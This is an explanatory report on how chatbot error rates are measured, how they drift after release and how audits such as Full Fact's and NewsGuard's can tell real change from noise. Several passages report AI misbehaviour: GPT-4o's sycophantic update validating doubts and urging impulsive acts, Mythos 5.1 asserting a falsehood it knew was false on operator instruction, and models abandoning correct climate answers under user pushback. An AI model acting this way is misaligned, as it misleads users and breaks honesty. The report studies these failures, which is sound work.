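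Any two of the three measures determine the third. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers must have been wrong. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon it gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies the shares in the last row:

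| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The shares are rounded, so a row may not total 100%. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 at its highest setting but was not in the top three for accuracy, so it was wrong on at most about 18% of the questions.

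A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. But the best models have improved on both counts. Shortly after the test came out in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version of the test.

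Anthropic ran the public questions of AA-Omniscience on Mythos 5.1 without web search and found that it abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so users would see more errors from it. Its net score was 0.57 out of 1, slightly below its predecessor's but within the margin of error. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models. When the operator's instructions asked for it, the model wrote, for example, that the moon landing was fake. More knowledge would not prevent this kind of error, because the model had identified the claim as false in its written reasoning.

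OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring persistence. OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, ran new models on them, and recorded whether each model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

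The choice of conversations may favour the newer model, though. Suppose two systems each fail persistently on a tenth of all questions, but not the same tenth. Users of the old system flag its errors, and the developer then tests both systems on the flagged questions. The old system fails on all of them and the new one on perhaps a tenth, even though they are equally accurate overall. If the OpenAI set includes conversations with Sol, it contains errors that Sol is known to make and none that only Astra makes. The test is good evidence that the old errors are gone, but weaker evidence that the newer model makes fewer errors overall.

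### Longer reasoning, larger models and persistence

Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance to measure how much of it would recur if someone asked again, which a count of wrong answers doesn't show. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

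Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much less consistent. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to correct themselves. Long reasoning that a model produces unprompted therefore seems to have a different effect from a larger reasoning allowance.

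Averaging several answers removes the inconsistent part. With E independent answers, the expected result is:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE / E

The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each question of a science test and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, averaging ten answers cuts the total error from 0.10 to 0.046, and squared bias makes up 87% of the remainder. A product that combines several attempts before it replies would make fewer errors, but most of the remaining errors would be persistent.

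Size has a similar effect on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. On the hardest questions, bias in the Qwen models fell with size at least as fast as variance, so larger models were limited mainly by inconsistency. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

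This evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, but it suggests that errors in long research tasks or programming should vary a fair amount from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt will often expose them. Errors on short factual questions should be more persistent, and these are the questions that people most often ask a chatbot without checking the answer.

The result also depends on training toward the right answer. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's average distance from its training objective and the distance between that objective and what its developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers. They expect it to dominate as models improve wherever the objective is poorly specified. Human approval is a poorly specified objective when raters can't tell which answer is true.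 A more capable model trained on their ratings could agree with a mistaken user more consistently than a weaker model would.

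## How answers change after a model is released

A model's parameters usually stay fixed from its release until the developer replaces it, but its answers can still change for five main reasons. The developer may bring in a new version or rewrite the standing instructions. The software that runs the model may fail. The world and the web pages that the system retrieves may also change. Finally, answers often get worse as a conversation grows longer. Starting a new conversation fixes only this last problem.

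### Updates and the prime-number dispute

Companies often keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it, so users can't easily tell an update from chance variation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. One task was to say whether a number, such as 17077, is prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

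Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all the test numbers were prime. On such a test, a program that does no arithmetic would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". They tried composite numbers too and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, the update changed the model's default answer but left its ability much the same. They found a similar flaw in the paper's programming test. The June version added formatting marks around its code, and the test marked the code wrong because it wouldn't run as pasted, without checking whether the program itself was correct.

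Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include as many composite numbers as primes. If the results on the primes stayed the same, the new scores also give the accuracy on composites:

| Test | March 2023 version | June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Composites only (implied) | about 70% | nearly 100% |

The June column fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation almost perfectly, but the March column doesn't, because a model that always said "prime" would get no composites right. The March version may have had some ability to tell primes from composites, though perhaps not much. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could get about 70% of them right by checking little more than the last digit.

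The dispute matters for drift because a small change in a model can cause a large change in its score when all the test questions have the same answer. The change still affected users, since the June version almost always gave the wrong answer when they asked about a prime number. The update had removed some persistent errors on composite numbers but added many more on primes.

### The GPT-4o rollback

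On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

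OpenAI released the update after automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. As a first remedy, OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old model, but it could not reverse any decisions people had already made on the updated model's advice.

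### Changed instructions for Grok

Changing a chatbot's instructions requires no retraining and can affect every user at once. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said that on May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of the Grok account that answers posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that the change violated its policies and that it would publish the instructions, require review before anyone changed them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

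In July the same account posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post the bot was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. These instructions made the bot susceptible to extremist views in users' posts, and xAI removed the code.

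In both cases the output was public and so bizarre that people noticed within hours. An instruction that led a chatbot to leave out one kind of source would be much harder to spot, and the resulting errors could last for months.

### Faults in the serving software

A model's answers depend on its parameters and on the ordinary software that sends each request to a server, runs the calculation and picks the next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this kind of software that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

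The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share. In the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%. The second fault came from a wrong setting that sometimes gave a high probability to words that didn't belong in the answer, so a user who asked in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. In the third, a change to the code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system was supposed to choose from the most probable words, but the bug sometimes removed the most probable one.

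Faults like these mostly produce random errors, because they affect some requests and not others. The routing fault was less random for individual users, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints confusing. Anthropic adds that its own tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

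### When the retrieved pages change

A system with retrieval can correct an error overnight, without any change to the model, if someone publishes a page with the right answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how often this happens. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

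In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after it. Most concerned images or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model labelled a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. One Gemini model produced the false claim that Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Many of the 33 cases involved more than one model, and counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers. Full Fact does not report how many answers it collected, so these numbers don't yield an error rate.

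The publication of Full Fact's articles often helped models correct their answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards, and so did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and about Hopkins. But errors continued in five cases. Two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated and gave the wrong year for a video of a march. Grok still accepted as real an AI-generated video of a protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

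The sixth error after publication was new. Grok's earlier answer was correct that Keir Starmer had not banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from Britain, but it included a made-up quotation from Mamdani. After the fact check appeared, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation but falsely stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

When a corrected answer cites the fact check, the fact check very probably caused the correction. Without a citation, the evidence is weaker, because the answer may have changed by chance. A model that randomly gets a question wrong half the time will give a wrong answer and then a right one in a quarter of pairs of tries, even if its sources stay the same. It will give two wrong answers just as often, so some of the errors that remained may not be persistent. Full Fact would need to ask each question several times before and after publication to tell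 these cases apart.

Two of the companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the channel for software developers, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. X did not comment. The objections weaken any claim about what ordinary users saw. But Google tested its website after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the results don't show how the website would have answered before then. The newest Gemini model in the trial also produced two of the five errors that persisted.

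A test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found the same pattern in consumer products. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which summarises a Japan Times report, describes an October 2026 video that made a baseless accusation against a candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated the accusation at first, but referred to fact-checkers once they had widely debunked it. Microsoft said that reliable information had initially been scarce. AI Overviews alone has 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google figures cited in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, so even an error that lasts a few days can reach many people.

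Chatbots used to avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most declined the majority of news and politics questions in 2024, but by 2025 they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts, often using web search. The share of Gemini's answers that contained false information rose from 7% to 17% over the same period, while Claude's did not change.

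### When the world changes

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister in July 2026, but the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister on September 15. The error appeared in a second study by Full Fact, which asked five systems (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. That would be about 7,700 answers if each system answered each question once a day.

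Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* sets out the five criteria its staff used to judge AI answers. They checked whether an answer was accurate and up to date, gave good sources, admitted uncertainty, and handled political questions in a balanced way. They also checked consistency, meaning whether a system gives materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changes. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

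In Full Fact's test, the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But they repeatedly presented old information as current. TRT Haber, the Turkish news service, reports that when Full Fact asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the old figure without qualification. The rate had changed more than a year earlier, so the timing of the change alone doesn't explain the error. The old figure had probably been on the web for longer and on more pages.

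In other cases, right and wrong answers alternated. Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy. The women's team won the European Championship in 2022 and again in 2025, and several systems answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The facts did not change between those days, so the alternation must have come from randomness in how the systems choose words, from different search results or from an update. Someone who asked only once could not have known that the answer might differ the next day, and an auditor who tested a system on only one day would have recorded a clear success or failure. Distinguishing such alternation from drift requires a statistical test.

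An AI system that uses current sources can still give a wrong answer. When Full Fact asked AI systems how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, most got it right, but on August 4 Gemini gave 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to August 1, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction was correct, but the result wrongly included arrivals on August 1. A reader who looked up both numbers would have found them accurate and might well have trusted the answer.

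Full Fact also found errors unrelated to time. The rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on several questions, and several systems gave one country's rule as if it applied to all four. One system failed to give a coherent answer. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. He wants them to check live, authoritative sources for facts that may have changed. OpenAI replied that newer models continue to make fewer errors.

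Chatbots can keep up with the news when they search for it. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, and the best three answered about 94% to 96% correctly. Questions about that morning's news clearly require a search, but a chatbot may not search when asked about the prime minister or a benefit rate, because the model already has an answer from its training text. This may be why outdated answers to such questions persist.

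### Errors within one long conversation

The simplest assumption about a long task is that the chance of an error is the same at every step. If the chance is ε and the steps are independent, then:

CHANCE OF *n* FAULTLESS STEPS = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system makes errors on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 70 steps without an error is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 93%. A long task therefore often fails even if the system's accuracy stays constant, so a count of failed conversations cannot by itself prove that accuracy declined. To detect a decline, researchers have to compare the error rates at early and late steps.

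*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning, yet accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier turns with artificial ones, varied the share of wrong answers in them, and compared accuracy at the same late turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Some accuracy was lost even with a faultless history, so length mattered too. Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer but were still affected by their own errors. Models that reasoned in writing before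 each answer largely avoided this effect.

Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% afterward. The chance of completing 70 steps without a mistake is still 49%, as it would be at a constant 1%, because the rate doesn't change until the first mistake. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.7 to about 1.5. An early mistake leads to more errors on average than a late one because more steps follow it.

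People often explain what they want from a chatbot bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, with 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. They broke complete instructions for tasks such as programming and summarising into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance was nearly as good as with the original instruction, so the drop came from the gradual delivery and not from the rewording.

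Laban and colleagues repeated each simulation to measure how much the results varied. A model's score in its better runs fell by about 15%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with guesses and keep building on those guesses. Most of the added error is variance across conversations rather than bias, but within a conversation the mistake persists. Asking again in the same chat may therefore fail where a new chat with all the details in the first message would succeed. Both experiments used models that have since been replaced, and the second also used simulated users, who could not notice and clear up misunderstandings as a person might.

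The user's objections can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers at University College London and UNESCO asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions about the climate, such as the claim that CO₂ is not the main cause of climate change. According to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), it made no difference whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic, but accuracy fell by 30% to 35% after several rounds of confident objections. When a model changed its answer, it usually did so after the first "I don't think that's right".

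Models don't give in to users on every subject. UA.News also reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots kept rejecting widespread conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users repeatedly insisted on them. Developers may have trained their models to hold firm on elections, or the false claims may have been easier to recognise. Either way, a chatbot's resistance to pressure on one subject is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

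## Telling a real change in the error rate from noise

If an auditor finds an error rate of 10% in spring and 8% in autumn, the chatbot may have improved, or the autumn sample may have contained fewer errors by chance. Different questions or a different judge could also explain the gap. To rule these out, the auditor has to keep what the rate measures the same, collect enough answers, and check the judge as well as the chatbot.

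### Fixing what the rate means

An error rate depends on the unit counted and how abstentions are treated, so the auditor has to keep both the same in every round. The weight given to serious errors also matters and can reverse a trend. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong in the first round, two of them dangerously, and 8 of 100 are wrong in the next, four of them dangerously. The plain error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but if a dangerous error counts as much as five ordinary ones, the weighted total rises from 18 to 24.

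The auditor also has to decide which questions the test represents. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of a similar kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. A clear difference between two models on a fixed test may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on other questions.

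### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose every answer is to a different question and the auditor wants to detect a fall from 10% to 8%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of noticing a real one. The number of answers needed in each round is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

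The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single answer in the two rounds, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so detecting a fall of one point, from 10% to 9%, takes about 13,500 answers per round. An auditor with only 400 answers per round would miss the fall from 10% to 8% about five times in six.

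Asking the same questions in both rounds reduces the number of questions needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. If the scores in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,600 questions are enough to detect the same fall. In Miller's example, where answers are scored between 0 and 1 instead of marked right or wrong, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas tend to make error bars much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

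### Why repeated questions add little

Full Fact's 22 questions, asked on 70 days, would give 1,540 answers from each system. As evidence about similar questions in general, they are worth far less than 1,540 answers to different questions. To estimate how much less, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect:

DESIGN EFFECT = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per question, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 69 × 0.5 = 35.5, so the 1,540 answers carry as much information as about 43 independent ones. Continuing for 700 days would raise that only to 44. The 1,540 answers would be equivalent to 1,540 independent ones for the imaginary system R, whose errors are random (ρ = 0), and to 22 for system P, whose errors are all persistent (ρ = 1).

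Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and measured high correlations, between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model got the same result on all five tries for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 23%. The researchers used a setting that makes answers less random than usual, which probably raised the correlations.

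Zhou and colleagues also calculated that if an analyst treats all the answers as independent, the margin of error is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. The margin for those 99 should be narrower because an auditor who cares only about them can ignore the possibility that another selection would have been harder. Daily repetition can therefore show quite precisely whether a system's answers to 22 particular questions have changed, but not whether its answers to other questions have.

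Questions with different wording can still be near copies of each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. An audit that asks ten questions about each of ten news stories probably has the same weakness. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage.

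### Correcting for an imperfect judge

In large audits a language model often judges the answers, and it makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it marks as right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. For error rates it reads:

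TRUE RATE = (OBSERVED RATE + SPECIFICITY − 1) / (SENSITIVITY + SPECIFICITY − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and marks 15% of answers as wrong, the true error rate is 0.10/0.85, or about 11.8%. The judge's figure is too high because right answers are so common that the 5% of them it marks as wrong outnumber the wrong answers it misses.

Now suppose the specificity falls to 0.92. The judge still catches 90% of the wrong answers but now marks 8% of the right ones as wrong, so the observed rate rises to 17.6% although the chatbot has not changed. An auditor who kept using the old correction would estimate the true rate at 14.9%, an apparent rise of three points.

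Sensitivity and specificity are estimates based on answers that people have labelled. Suppose the judge grades 3,200 answers and people label another 200 chosen at random, about 24 of which turn out to be wrong. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 4.0 points either way, compared with 1.1 if the judge were perfect. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.5 points, so the thousands of machine judgments add little precision. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly on the answers. On an easier test, a judge did give a more precise result.

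Prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate from the same labels. It takes the error rate that people found in the labelled answers and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. In the example, the best adjustment reduces the margin to about 3.0 points.

The two methods depend on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the labelled answers than in the rest. The correction formula avoids this problem but assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can differ greatly between models. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges were much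 less reliable on Gemma's answers. When the same correction was applied to both models, Gemma appeared 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with the other. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but put its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

An auditor who tests a chatbot before and after an update is also comparing two models, so the new version's outputs need their own human labels.

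### When the judge changes

The judge is usually a commercial model too, and its developer may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled answers and regularly having the current judge grade them again. Since the answers stay the same, any shift in their grades must come from a change in the judge. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

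A new version of an AI judge can be more lenient than the old one as well as stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. No correction can repair that, because the scores no longer separate good proposals from bad ones. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 gradings of a fixed set can reveal which kind of change has happened. But the newer Gemma model looked much stricter on proposals prepared for the check than on ordinary ones, so a fixed set should resemble the material the judge normally grades.

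Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge may agree less with people when the mix of cases changes. A set of old answers would not reveal this, since it contains none of the new cases. Auditors therefore also need people to label some new answers in each round.

### Finding a change in a series

Frequent testing creates many chances for a false alarm. Li simulated streams of grades in which nothing changed and applied a common check, repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. The check raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring a released model like an industrial process, with alarm rules that balance false alarms against delay in detecting real changes.

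Take an invented audit that grades 400 answers to different questions each week. The system's usual error rate is 10%, and chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/400), or 1.5 points. A control chart sets limits three standard deviations either side of the usual rate, here at 5.5% and 14.5%, and raises an alarm when a week falls outside them. All three series below stay within the limits:

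| Underlying rate | Wrong answers in weeks 1 to 12 (%) | Cumulative sum first above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable at 10% | 10.5, 9.0, 11.0, 8.5, 10.0, 11.0, 9.5, 10.5, 9.0, 11.5, 10.0, 9.5 | Never |
| Step from 10% to 13% after week 6 | 10.5, 9.0, 11.0, 8.5, 10.0, 11.0, 12.5, 13.5, 11.5, 14.0, 13.0, 13.5 | Week 10 |
| Slow rise from 10% to nearly 13% | 10.5, 9.5, 11.5, 9.5, 11.0, 12.0, 11.0, 12.5, 11.0, 13.5, 12.5, 12.0 | Week 11 |

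A cumulative-sum test adds up excesses that are too small to trigger an alarm in any single week. It starts at zero, and each week:

NEW SUM = OLD SUM + THIS WEEK'S RATE − 11, OR 0 IF THAT IS NEGATIVE

The 11 is the usual rate plus an allowance of one point. In the series with a step, the sum stays at 0 through week 6, then rises to 1.5, 4.0, 4.5 and finally 7.5, which is above the alarm threshold of 6. The cumulative sum's advantage over the control chart is greater for small changes. If the rate rose only to 11.5%, the control chart would take about 35 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative sum about 11 weeks. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

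Change-point detection can then estimate when the change happened. One simple method tries every way of splitting the series in two and chooses the split that leaves the least variation within each part. For the series with a step, it correctly splits after week 6, where the average goes from 10% to 13%. Because the method tries eleven splits and keeps the best, it takes stronger evidence to show that the change is real than it would for a date chosen in advance, such as the date of a known update. For the slow rise, a single step after week 5 fits almost as well as a straight line. Twelve weeks of data are not enough to tell a gradual rise from a sudden one of this size.

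A change in the mix of questions can look like a step in the error rate. Suppose the system gets 5% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones wrong. If a quarter of the questions are hard, the overall error rate is 10%. If the hard share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 13%, although the system is no worse at either kind. To rule this out, the auditor can track the error rate for each kind separately or give the kinds the same weights every week. On a mathematics test with 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, Qiu found that scores varied almost three times as much when each draw used only 12 of the combinations as when the mix was fixed.

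To check for a change after every answer, Li uses a running score that starts at 1. Each new grade multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 as long as nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone looks. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch to a more lenient judge in every run, while a test closely related to the cumulative-sum test detected it in 8% of runs.

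Some monitors look for changes in a model without grading its answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months by comparing the probabilities they gave to a single next word. This method can't show whether a model has become less accurate, but it can give auditors a date on which to check for a sudden change in the error rate.

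### Keeping the questions comparable

A fixed set of questions keeps the rounds comparable, but it becomes a worse measure over time. Some correct answers change, as when Britain gets a new prime minister. Published questions can end up in training text, and developers may fix the exact errors that an audit reported, so the score improves more than answers to other questions do. New questions avoid these problems, but the score may then change only because they are easier or harder.

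An auditor can link the rounds by keeping a common core of questions in the test. Suppose a system gets 10% of the questions wrong in the first round. The auditor keeps two thirds of the questions as the core, on which the error rate was also 10%, and replaces the rest. In the second round, the system gets 8% of the core and 14% of the new questions wrong. The overall error rate is still 10%, even though the rate on the core fell by two percentage points. The auditor can measure how much harder the new questions are than the retired ones by testing the same system on both sets on the same day.

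Each link between rounds adds uncertainty. If the estimate of each change has an independent standard error of one percentage point, the total change over nine links has a standard error of three points. The core questions also become less reliable over time, so the auditor should keep them secret, recheck their answer key before each round and replace them gradually.

Repeating each question a few times within a round is still worthwhile, because a single answer cannot show whether an error is persistent. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs were enough to estimate how much of the variation was random. After that, adding questions improves the estimate more than repeating them, unless new questions take far more work to write and check than extra answers take to collect.

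## What independent audits found between 2024 and 2026

Broadcasters, watchdogs and nonprofits audited chatbots many times between 2024 and 2026 and reported headline failure rates from 0% to 90%. They asked different questions and counted different things as failures, so an average of their figures would mean little.

In December 2024, the BBC tested how four AI assistants answered questions about the news, as Tobitt reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then extended the test to 18 countries in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). NewsGuard puts known falsehoods to chatbots and counts how often the chatbots repeat them. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives NewsGuard's yearly figures. *We tested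 how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar test of chatbots and search engines that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard.

Other audits covered American elections. An early one is AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024). The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* summarises a study that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published before the November 2026 midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) includes results from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit.

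| Audit | Questions | Judges | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, early 2024 | Election questions, five models | Majority of expert testers | Answers | 50% inaccurate |
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | False claims in the news, ten chatbots | NewsGuard | Prompts | 18% repeated the claim, 31% got no answer |
| BBC, December 2024 | 100 news stories, four assistants | BBC journalists | Answers | 51% had a significant problem |
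| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 30 news questions, four assistants | 271 journalists | Answers | 45% had a significant problem, 20% one of accuracy |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, ten chatbots | NewsGuard | Prompts | 35% repeated the claim, none got no answer |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Over 3,100 questions, four chatbots | Forum AI's own AI model | Answers about elections | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
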